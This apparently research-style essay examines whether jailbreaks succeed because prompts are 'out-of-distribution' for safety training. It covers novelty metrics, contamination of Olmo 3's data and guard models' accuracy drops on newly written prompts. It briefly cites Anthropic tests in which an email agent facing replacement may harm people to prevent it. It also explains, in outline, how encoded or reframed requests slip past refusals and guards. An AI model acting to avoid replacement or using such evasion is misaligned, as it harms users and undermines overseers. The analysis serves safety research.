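# What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model's safety behaviour

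## What "out-of-distribution" can refer to in a safety-trained model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and becomes able to continue almost any kind of document, including harmful ones. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or respond to them safely. Its most direct form, refusal training, trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

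A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Researchers often explain such a failure by calling the prompt "out-of-distribution" (OOD), a machine-learning term for data unlike the data a model learned from. They usually also mean that the model never learned to handle a prompt so unlike its safety training. This may well be true of some prompts, but to check it, we first have to specify which training data the prompt is unlike, and by what measure.

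Researchers have complained before that the term is loose. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found "little consensus on the formal definition of OOD examples". Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of data called OOD, and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

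### Unlike which data?

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. A shift is any difference between this distribution and the one the test data come from. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, adds pretraining as a separate distribution and sorts experiments by where the shift occurs, such as between pretraining and fine-tuning or between fine-tuning and test. A harmful request in an unfamiliar form would be a covariate shift in the review's terms. The inputs change, so $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$, but the correct response to a given input stays the same, $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$, so the model should still refuse.

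The choice of reference distribution matters a great deal for an assistant, because its training datasets differ so much in size. For Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) lists 6.0 terabytes of text in the main pretraining mix, compared with 3.08 gigabytes of example conversations, 811 megabytes of preference pairs and 483 megabytes of data for reinforcement learning. Together, the post-training sets are less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining mix, and safety data are a small part of those sets. In the Olmo 3 recipe as reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million examples in the first post-training stage.

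Post-training nevertheless changes behaviour a lot. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and had another language model judge the answers. The judge rated 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after training on example conversations and 3.9% at the end of post-training.

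A prompt can be familiar from pretraining but unlike the data used for safety training. The web is full of limericks, configuration files and Swahili, but a refusal dataset made mostly of plain English questions may contain none of them. The reverse also happens. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, includes machine-written adversarial prompts in its safety data, and some of these may resemble little on the web. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explicitly use post-training data as the reference. They tested on kinds of failure that they had kept out of a post-training set, while acknowledging that pretraining data may well contain them. They chose this reference because, they argue, a model learns most of its safety behaviour in post-training.

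A developer who knows its own data can be specific in the same way. Anthropic has traced misbehaviour by its Claude models in simulated agent tasks largely to gaps in safety training, where the vast majority of the relevant data at the time was ordinary chat without agentic tool use. Others with access to the data could check this explanation because it specifies both the dataset and the missing feature.

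Most outsiders have no such access. Their studies often fall under what the 2022 review calls "assumed shift", meaning that they claim to test generalisation without examining how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such studies had been rising, which the review attributes to very large training corpora, often closed to the public. Calling a jailbreak of a commercial model "out-of-distribution" is nearly always an assumption of this kind, though perhaps a sensible one, because the model's safety data are usually secret. Even open developers check only in part. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for leaked test questions that concentrates on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end.

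### Four measures of novelty

After choosing a dataset, we still have to choose how to measure a prompt's distance from it. Suppose the training data contain a single harmless prompt, "How do I remove a red wine stain from a wool carpet?" The new prompt "What gets merlot out of a woollen rug?" is closer to it in meaning, while "How do I remove a red wine label from a glass bottle?" is closer in wording.

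N-gram overlap counts shared runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $G_n(x)$ be the set of such runs in a prompt $x$, and $G_n(D)$ the set in the training data $D$. Then

$$O_n(x, D) = \frac{|G_n(x) \cap G_n(D)|}{|G_n(x)|}$$

and $1 - O_n$ measures surface novelty. With $n = 3$ the merlot prompt shares none of its six runs with the carpet prompt and scores 0. The bottle prompt shares five of ten and scores 0.5. Anyone who wanted to know which prompt a carpet lesson prepares a model for would get the answer backwards.

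The choice of $n$ also matters. *Tulu 3* uses runs of eight tokens. A test token counts as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also occurs in the training item, and a test item overlaps significantly if more than half of its tokens match the same training item. The carpet and bottle prompts share their first seven words, so by this rule (taking words as tokens) they do not overlap at all. Runs that are too short have the opposite problem and flag unrelated texts as overlapping. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model (a separate classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe) whose developers first matched runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows. They switched to runs of three words, which they concede cannot detect copies that have been translated or had certain surface changes.

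The count is crude but still useful for checking standard refusal tests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three of these tests with a safety corpus it used late in pretraining. It found overlap for 2 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, 3 of the 200 in the unsafe part of XSTest, and 196 of the 1,000 in BeaverTails, including 185 exact copies. A refusal score on the full BeaverTails set would therefore mix familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones.

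Perplexity drops the comparison with individual training items and asks how improbable a language model finds the text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if four tokens had been equally likely at every step. Perplexity depends on which model supplies $p$. The merlot prompt is unremarkable English under a general pretrained model, so measuring novelty relative to safety data requires fitting a model to those data, as Feng and colleagues do with the safe conversations in their training set. Low perplexity does not prove that a text is familiar. Arora and colleagues found that repetition alone makes a text much more probable to a language model. More generally, points from a different distribution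 can have a higher average likelihood than the training data, as happens when the training data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the points come from a narrow spike at its centre.

The remaining two measures work on vectors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

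$$d_{\cos}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and a prompt's embedding novelty can be its distance to the nearest training example. Invented two-number embeddings will do for illustration: (3, 4) for the carpet prompt, (4, 3) for merlot and (0, 5) for the bottle. The merlot prompt then lies at distance 0.04 from the carpet prompt and the bottle prompt at 0.2, which reverses the order that trigrams gave. This is the attraction of embeddings for anyone looking for semantic duplicates, training items with the same content as a test item in different words. Their cost is a practical weakness. *Soft Contamination* embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training sets in its list but only 1% of the pretraining data, and a search through a sample can miss the true nearest neighbour. Prompts can look more novel than they are.

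Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the training data as a cloud. With $h(x)$ the vector for prompt $x$, $\mu$ the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix,

$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(h(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance divides by the covariance, so a step counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose the data are centred on zero, with variance 9 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3.

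In practice $h(x)$ is often a layer of the model's own activations, and an input from a class wholly absent from training can produce activations well within the range of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The detector scored 0.537 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Classifying the training images had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier's activations for the two overlapped.

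### Whether the model handles the prompt

None of the four formulas contains the model's answer. Feng and colleagues, who build novelty detectors from perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to run beside a guard model, put the contrast as two questions: "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" There is also the question of what the model itself does. A handled prompt is one to which the model reliably gives the response that its safety training aimed at. To estimate this, draw $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the same prompt and let $s(x, y_k)$ be 1 if a judge finds that $y_k$ is the intended kind of response, and 0 otherwise:

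$$H(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x, y_k)$$

This adapts the unsafe rate over repeated samples that Latif and colleagues define. They point out that a missing answer is not a successful refusal, which is a reason to count safe responses directly. Showing that a model responds safely and reliably to a prompt takes more samples than most evaluations collect. Ten refusals in ten tries are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of about 26%. An audit with one response per prompt, such as theirs, can give a good average over many prompts but gives little information about any one of them.

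How novel an input is doesn't determine how well a model handles it, as older work on text classifiers showed. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned one model to classify film-review snippets as positive or negative and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Perplexity separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987), yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. Another model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on sentences from other genres, which perplexity detected about as easily (0.967). Perplexity therefore couldn't be used to identify which model had become less accurate. How far refusal in chat models resembles these classifiers has to be measured separately, but there too it makes sense to look for all four combinations of familiar or novel input and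 good or bad handling.

| | Handled | Unhandled |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A plain harmful request, worded almost as in the refusal data. The model refuses. | The same plain request. The model answers it, for instance because later training weakened the refusal. |
| **Novel** | The request in a language that the refusal data lack. The model refuses anyway. | The request in a format that the refusal data lack. The model answers it. |

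The OOD explanation is about the lower right cell, but the other three need explaining too. On AILuminate, the second set of harmful requests that Latif and colleagues used, the Olmo 3 Instruct model gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts after the training stage that used example conversations and to 9.8% after the next two stages. The prompts were exactly as far from those example conversations as before, so greater distance did not cause the increase in unsafe answers.

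Anthropic's agent tests provide a possible example of a model handling a novel prompt. A model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has the chance to do something harmful to prevent this. Anthropic calls this setting out-of-distribution relative to its alignment data, which consisted of simple single-turn conversations, because it differs in several ways, including long contexts and tool use. With an additional training method, abbreviated MSM, fine-tuning on those conversations still led to better behaviour in the agent setting. This improvement moves the model towards the lower left cell, but may not make its behaviour reliable enough to belong there.

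### The view that novelty explains failure

The best-known statement of the OOD explanation is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded, and proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to be safe. This does not require an unfamiliar prompt. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can understand and act on some inputs to which its safety training does not extend.

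Wei and colleagues' main example is a harmful request rewritten in a standard machine encoding. When the prompt also asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 complied with 34% of 32 harmful requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, largely because it could not interpret the input. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem and may worsen it, since every new capability adds to what safety training has to cover.

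They call it "plausible" that the model fails to refuse because the input is far out-of-distribution, and they describe their confirmation as indirect because the models were proprietary. In the test just described, where both the request and the reply had to be encoded, GPT-4 still refused 66% of the requests. When only the request had to be encoded, it refused 88% and complied with 9%. If encoded text was as unfamiliar from safety training as they suppose, GPT-4 refused most of these requests even though they were out-of-distribution. It may have refused some without understanding them, since GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the requests in the second test although it could not follow instructions in that encoding. Even so, the request was encoded in both GPT-4 tests, and compliance was 34% when the reply had to be encoded too, compared with 9% when it did not.

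The idea has spread widely since. *Playing the Fool*, a paper on jailbreaks, claims that moving a harmful input outside the data used for safety alignment makes the model less certain that the input has malicious intent, and so easier to jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more guarded, calling competing objectives and mismatched generalization a "prominent hypothesis" and saying that the specific reasons for failure are not well enough understood.

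In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues more generally that an AI system presumably did not do bad things in training, or nobody would have deployed it. If it does bad things in deployment, the likely cause is some difference between the two environments. He counts jailbreaks as an adversarial form of this distribution shift. Plaut grants several exceptions. A fault may have been present in training but too rare for anyone to find, or the developers may have found it and judged it acceptable. Several agents that are each safe alone may do harm together, and privacy problems seem to him largely unrelated to distribution shift. He presents the framework as one useful way of thinking about safety, among others.

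As a reason to expect trouble in new settings, the argument seems sound. It gives much less help with a particular failure. Any prompt that is not an exact copy of a training item differs from the training data in some respect, so a search for a difference after the fact will always succeed. If the failure is itself the evidence that the prompt was out-of-distribution, the explanation is circular. To make a prediction of it, one has to fix the dataset and the measure first, score the prompts before seeing any answers, and then ask whether

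$$P(\text{unhandled} \mid \text{novel}) > P(\text{unhandled} \mid \text{familiar})$$

and by how much. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes a related demand of the monitors that watch a system at runtime: researchers should rate them by the wrong predictions they catch, because good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs "can give a false impression of safety".

### A missing response and an unused one

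Even if a model does fail more often on novel prompts, that would not show that it never learned to handle them. Suppose a model always refuses a request in plain English but always answers it in some odd format. The safe response may be missing, because training never gave the model one that applies to that format. Or it may be unused, because the model has a safe response but something about the format prevents it from appearing. Failure rates alone can't distinguish these cases. A further test on the same weights could, such as drawing many more samples or pushing the model slightly towards caution without changing the prompt. If the model refuses in three samples out of ten, the safe response is not missing, though the prompt still counts as unhandled.

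Wei and colleagues write that GPT-4 had probably never been trained to refuse encoded requests. This describes the training data but doesn't establish what the model learned from it, because a model can generalise and respond well to inputs it was never trained on.

Anthropic's diagnosis of the agent failures is that Claude had not properly learned how to behave in such scenarios and fell back on habits from pretraining, which is close to the missing-response reading. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, leans toward the other reading, that safety training instilled something that produces refusals in familiar conditions but is not the intended rule. It agrees that jailbreaks are out-of-distribution for safety training, but argues that models apparently know a flagrantly harmful request is bad even while they comply with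 it. This argument is weaker than it may look, because a model could recognise a request as harmful and still have no tendency to refuse it in that form.

A true gap is easiest to see where the training data don't determine the right answer. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface now finds a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and no prompt can elicit an answer that the data never settled. A harmful request in an odd format differs in at least one respect, because the developers clearly want the model to refuse it and the refusal data cover the plain version. The model may or may not connect the two versions. If it doesn't, the obvious fix is to train it on examples in the new format. If it does and complies anyway, more examples may still help, but so might anything that elicits the refusal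 it has already learned.

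## Paraphrased training data: text that looks new but has been learned

Developers seldom publish their safety training data, so it is hard to check whether a model connects two versions of the same request. This is easier to check with reasoning tests, because researchers can search an open training corpus to see what the model was trained on and can mark its answers right or wrong. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the source of the Olmo 3 dataset sizes given earlier, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They then fine-tuned models on such duplicates to find out what the models learned from them.

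The paper uses the term "soft contamination" for training on semantic duplicates of test items. It uses "shallow generalization" for gains that reach other items of the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) but not related benchmarks. In one example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the test item asks for a function that reports whether two lists have any element in common. A post-training example asks for a list of everything two lists have in common. The wording differs, but a model that can solve the second task can also solve the first.

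### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched in two stages. They first embedded the post-training sets and the small pretraining sample mentioned earlier, about 260 gigabytes of text, and ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to each test item (one minus the cosine distance defined earlier). Very similar texts do not necessarily pose the same problem, so the researchers then had a language model judge up to 100 close candidates per item from each of five datasets. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first model flagged.

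Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest candidates. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and easier problems were more likely to have one. A manual review of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, found no duplicates. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

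The figures for MBPP and CodeForces depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Among 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, only 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language and another 15.3% were near-verbatim restatements. In 63.2%, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. For MBPP, 19.3% of pairs were paraphrases and 42.9% shared an algorithm. In some of these pairs, learning one problem may not be enough to solve the other. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A programmer who knows the second solution still has to notice that counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

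The judge also made mistakes. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, and they conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. That doesn't quite follow for the share of items with "at least one" duplicate, because each additional candidate is another chance for a false positive. In the same check, the first judge called 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs duplicates. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99% of the time. The second judge presumably removed many of these errors, and the MBPP result does not depend on them, because about 90% of the items already had a duplicate when the researchers considered only the closest match. There were no false positives among the unrelated CodeForces pairs, but the check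 included only 23 of them.

The search also tests how well embedding similarity measures novelty. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. Similarity is therefore a useful guide, but a novelty score usually relies on the single nearest training example. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 75.9% had one among their closest 100. For nearly half the problems, the score would therefore measure the distance to a text that doesn't teach the solution, even though one that does is further down the list. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing similarity thresholds with a small classifier that takes both texts as input. They trained two on their judge's labels, and both matched those labels on 95–97% of held-out pairs.

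### Why the usual filters miss them

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, a step called decontamination. Nearly all of their published methods look for shared strings, typically runs of 10 to 20 tokens. A report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter but doesn't name the method. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of these pipelines and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The best single method, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for a shared string of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own pipeline removed 5.8% and 0.1%. All the methods together removed only 10.9% and 0.6%.

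As with the carpet and merlot prompts, a problem with a new story around it, or a solution in another programming language, may share no long run of text with the test item. But the removal rates probably understate somewhat how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already done a normal clean-up of its data by matching strings, which removed some of the easiest copies before the search began, so the rates cover only the duplicates that remained.

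A clean result from a string filter shows only that the model wasn't trained on the test item in those words. The item may still not be new to the model, because the training data could contain a paraphrase of it.

### What models learn from duplicates

Finding a duplicate in the data does not prove that the model learned from it. To test whether models learn from duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen items), with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original wording of both halves. They also tested it on a benchmark related to each original benchmark: another set of detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises) for MBPP.

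They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. A MuSR story comes from a tree of facts that determines the culprit, so they generated a new story from the same tree, or changed branches that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the clues, shuffled them, or moved them to a new domain, such as from colours to shapes. For MBPP, they used alternative Python solutions, which they checked by running them. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

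| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
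| | All three changes together | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Alternative solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on rewritten stories raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as fine-tuning on exact copies did, and the gain was the same on the seen and unseen halves. The unseen items had no exact or semantic duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so training on other murder mysteries from the same generating procedure, with good worked solutions, was enough to produce the gain. The quality of the solutions also mattered. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy in a shorter run ended near 82% instead of 86–87%. The model seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery rather than the answers to particular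 ones.

It is less clear how narrowly the model learned. Its score on the related detective benchmark stayed flat, as shallow generalization predicts, but Olmo 3 scores only 28% there, and guessing would give about 24%. A test this hard for the model may not detect a real improvement in reasoning. The paper calls the flat score weak evidence against transfer.

The results on ZebraLogic were different. Training on exact copies raised the model's score by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Paraphrases changed almost nothing, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a compounding shift, in which the altered puzzles and the reasoning written for them end up too far from the test. Neither half was properly unseen, since the model had already trained on about half of the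 original puzzles during reinforcement learning. Still, the altered puzzles did not help the model solve test items with the same logical structure, so learning one version of a puzzle does not always carry over to an equivalent one.

MBPP is a different kind of exception, because the gains spread further than the theory predicts. Exact copies raised the seen half by 16.6 points and the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks like memorization. Alternative solutions raised the seen half by 8.7 points and the unseen half by 7.2, and also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. These solutions may have taught general programming skills, because Claude was instructed to take a different approach each time and to write an explanatory comment above every line of code.

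As the table shows, training on the texts closest to the test items in embedding space, excluding duplicates, did not help on any of the three benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, where most of the close texts were much easier puzzles, accuracy fell by 14 points. This suggests that closeness in embedding space is not what prepares a model for a test item.

This control is informative, but it is stronger for MBPP than for MuSR. The closest texts to MuSR stories had a similarity of only about 0.4, so the model was trained on the nearest items available even though none were close. MBPP does have close neighbours in the corpus, but the differences there are small. The score on the unseen half was 53.6% after training on alternative solutions and 48.8% after training on near non-duplicates, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap could be chance. The experiments therefore give good reason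 not to treat embedding proximity as proof that training has prepared a model for a test item, but they don't show that near neighbours never help.

A further experiment used a dose closer to real training. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP items were duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replacing 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 test items. After ten passes through these data, the base version of Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the other 125 items, compared with 51.0% for a version trained only on clean data. The gains for two of Alibaba's Qwen models were 9.9 and 11.4 points. Olmo 3 had shown no difference after five passes, however, and part of its later lead came from the clean version getting worse. The dose was also realistic only for each item separately, since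 duplicates of one benchmark together made up a large share of the training examples, 5%.

### Fragments and facts

A model may also reproduce strings or facts that it read in altered form. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye studied strings and found that a model can memorize a passage by combining overlapping fragments of several inexact copies. They call this mosaic memory.

In the first experiment in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each. They hid ten versions of each passage in a book, the original and nine copies with some tokens replaced. To measure memorization, they checked how well the model's loss separated these passages from 100 similar unseen ones. The AUROC was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 with 4 tokens replaced in each altered copy, and 0.68 with 32 replaced.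 A single copy of the original gave 0.59, so the altered copies clearly added to memorization.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the final version of the work, measures how many exact copies each altered copy is worth, a quantity written $\rho$. It is calculated from the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUROC as a set of altered ones. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, $\rho$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 across four models, so two altered copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, $\rho$ was still 0.13 to 0.19. A copy with one random token inserted between runs of 20 original tokens still kept 0.83 of its effect, while the same runs scattered separately through the training data kept 0.48.

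Meaning does little to connect these fragments. Replacement tokens that preserved the sense of the passage worked only marginally better than ones that did not, and the results for paraphrases suggest that models remember them mainly through the words they share with the original. Overlap in wording is therefore a better guide to verbatim recall than similarity of meaning, as long as scattered overlap is counted along with long unbroken runs. In SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset already cleaned of duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues estimate that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 near-copies that differ from it by about 10%.

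Facts behave differently from strings. The clearest evidence comes from *HUBBLE*, for which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted known texts in training data and pretrained models on it from scratch. (This is Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, not the Wei of *Jailbroken*.) For most of the models, a planted text appeared verbatim between 1 and 256 times. For two models, they replaced the repetitions of invented biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with paraphrases.

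Given the rest of a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked out the missing fact every time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. Given only the name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model on biographies that had appeared many times. Varied wording seems to have led the model to associate the facts with the person rather than with one fixed sentence. Model size mattered, since a 1-billion-parameter version could not produce the facts in its own words.

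Models that had read paraphrases of MMLU questions scored at chance on the originals. Wei, Godbole and colleagues suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining leads to memorization rather than an ability to do the task. A simpler possibility is that the models were too weak at multiple-choice exams to use whatever the paraphrases had taught them. They trained on only 100 billion tokens, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on that much text scores 28.0% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The equivalent model trained on 500 billion tokens scores 53.9%, but the paraphrase experiment did not extend to that scale.

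The same models also showed the opposite pattern, handling some familiar-looking text badly. In WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, each item has a twin that differs in a few words and has the opposite answer. Items resemble "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to. After training on one twin, the models did worse on the other than on items with no related item in the training data, even though these twins were among the least novel items in the test by word overlap. Accuracy also sometimes fell when a familiar item appeared in a different question format.

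### From reasoning to refusal

These experiments all measure reasoning or recall. None contains a harmful request or a refusal, so applying their results to safety training is an inference, and it is not obvious in which direction refusal should differ.

Refusal might carry over to new wordings more easily than reconstructing an algorithm or retrieving a name, because the model only has to recognise that a request belongs to a broad class and give roughly the same kind of answer each time. The MuSR result suggests that models can learn a class of problems from a modest number of examples. But safety training also has to teach a model to answer harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Small differences in wording therefore determine the right response, much as in WinoGrande, and a model could learn to rely on the wrong ones. Only tests with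 reworded harmful requests can show how well refusal carries over.

The point about measurement is safer to generalize. A string search would have missed most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so an outsider who finds no close match for a jailbreak in a public refusal dataset can't conclude that the model never trained on an equivalent. A close match in embedding space doesn't show that the model did train on one, either.

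### Guard models on public and new prompts

Contamination may directly affect safety tests of guard models, because developers can draw on the same public collections of harmful prompts that evaluators later use as tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether ten guard models correctly labelled 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on public prompts, fell furthest, from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

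Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public tests, and recommends judging guards by how well they generalize. Both points need to be checked against the different mix of harmless and harmful prompts in the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and most guards are more accurate on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. The last two columns of the table give rough estimates of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set, assuming it was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both.

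| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Harmful caught, public (est.) | Harmful caught, new (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 59% | 50% |
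| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% | 50% | 49% |

The correction reduces Nemotron's drop by about ten points and leaves Qwen3Guard's as large as before. It also makes the smallest drop, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's, look less impressive. That guard caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and was wrong on a third of the harmless ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest drop, also separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly.

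Some errors occurred because the guard model answered the prompt like an ordinary assistant instead of labelling it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These errors had nothing to do with recognising harm, and a guard that makes them may still be able to classify the prompt, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

The main alternative to contamination as an explanation for the drop is that the new prompts were harder. Young says the public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones place it in a plausible business or research setting. One example reads like a routine question from a supplier. Even if two annotators agreed that such a prompt was harmful, a guard model could reasonably need more context to classify it correctly. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges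 that a shift in the kind of prompt, or overfitting to a style, could have caused the drop even if the training data contained no test items.

Results within the public data support this reading. Across all the guards, error rates on the categories of JailbreakBench, a set of mostly direct requests, ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%. The rate was 56.9% on jailbreaks that other researchers had collected online in 2022 and 2023. Both sets were public before the test, so the guards' developers could have trained on either. Differences in difficulty or style can evidently produce large gaps in error rates even when both sets are public.

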